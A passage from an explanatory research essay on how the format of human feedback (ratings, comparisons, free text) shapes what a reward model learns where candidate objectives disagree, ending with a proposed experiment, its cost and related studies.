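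| Choice | People | Model, all pairs equally common | Model, A–C pair 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% | 79% |
| B over C | 80% | 60% | 79% |
| A over C | 50% | 70% | 93% |

In the last column, the model predicts with near certainty that people prefer A to C, although people are evenly split on that comparison in the data. If A against C is where the learned objectives disagree, a few answers about it will barely change what the system learns. The designer has to ask about it often or give those answers more weight.

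More data of the same kind does not help. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on up to 131,072 simulated comparisons. The predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the choices fitted the formula, and still off by 6.6 points when the choices did not.

Pukdee and colleagues also define a measure called connectivity, which comes close to describing the problem of divergence mathematically. Connectivity is the lowest value, over any two candidate reward functions, of their disagreement on the training pairs divided by their disagreement on the test cases. If two candidates agree on every training pair but disagree on the test cases, connectivity is zero, and the training data cannot show which one is right.

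The researchers calculated connectivity for four real datasets, trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each, and tested all four models on cases from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. The two safety datasets had the lowest connectivity to the test cases, and their models scored 74% and 75%. A third dataset had the highest connectivity, and its model scored 78%, although it gave good and bad replies scores that were closer together. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data scored highest, at 82%. Another reward model supplied the correct answers for the test, so these scores measure agreement with that model and not directly with people.

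### Why an ordinary test score is not enough

A reward model can learn the wrong objective and still score almost as well on an ordinary test as one that learned the right objective. Suppose that "longest wait first" and "most years gained first" disagree on 1% of the test cases, and that people want the first. A model that learned the right objective might match people's answers 85% of the time on all cases, while a model that learned the wrong one would match them 85% of the time where the objectives agree and 15% where they disagree. Their overall scores would be 85.0% and 84.3%, a gap that could easily be due to chance on a test the size of RewardBench.

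If the designers have also removed contested pairs from the test, the gap may disappear. A high score then shows that the system trained with a given format learned what everyone already agreed on.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a system trained to answer questions, with training labels that are always correct. Even so, the system may learn either to give correct answers or to give the answers its human trainers would give, and only a test on cases where the trainers would be wrong can show which it learned.

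### An experiment at the points of divergence

Researchers could test the formats directly in four stages:

1. **Train on data that fit both objectives.** The system learns from kidney pairs in which the patient who has waited longer would also gain more years. The researchers check that both objectives explain the data equally well and make identical copies of the system.
2. **Ask where the objectives disagree.** They assign people at random to separate ratings, side-by-side ratings, forced choices, choices with strength, choices with "can't tell", or free text. Everyone has the same amount of time and the same pool of divergent pairs, and some pairs return later in the same format.
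3. **Continue training.** Each copy of the system learns from one person's answers. The researchers train on the ratings twice, once as numbers and once as comparisons, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training method.
4. **Test on new divergent pairs.** These have different numbers and wording, so a system cannot succeed by remembering the pairs it learned from. Ordinary pairs show whether the new training has damaged anything else.

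Half of the participants would apply an assigned policy, which gives every test case a correct answer. Applying the policy should take some judgement, such as weighing several features, or every format will score close to 100%. The other half would follow their own views, and the researchers would compare the system's decisions with these participants' later answers in all six formats, to avoid favouring the format used in training. If systems trained on ratings decide new cases differently from systems trained on comparisons, and by more than the repeated pairs can explain, the format has changed the learned objective.

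The test should also include cases where a format predictably misleads people. For instance, participants who rate patients one at a time may not realise that five years is a long wait. A system that repeats their mistake has learned to predict their answers, while one that avoids it has come closer to learning the assigned policy.

The researchers would need about 250 participants per format in the half with an assigned policy to detect a difference between success rates of 85% and 75%. With six formats and 15 minutes per participant, that half would cost about $6,750 at $18 an hour.

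Nobody appears to have published this experiment, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of it.

| Study | Human answers? | Formats compared | Objectives that disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Ratings and comparisons | No |
| Metz and colleagues | No | Six | No |
| Kompatscher and colleagues | Yes | Pairs and groups | No |
| Merker and colleagues, *Asking Smarter Questions* | Yes | Comparisons only | Yes |

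*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows one way to study the final stage. It describes an attempt to predict an agent's behaviour from how it learned, using agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 environments unlike those used in training. Also varying the answer format between pipelines would bring this work close to the proposed experiment. So would adding ratings and free text to the study by Merker and colleagues.
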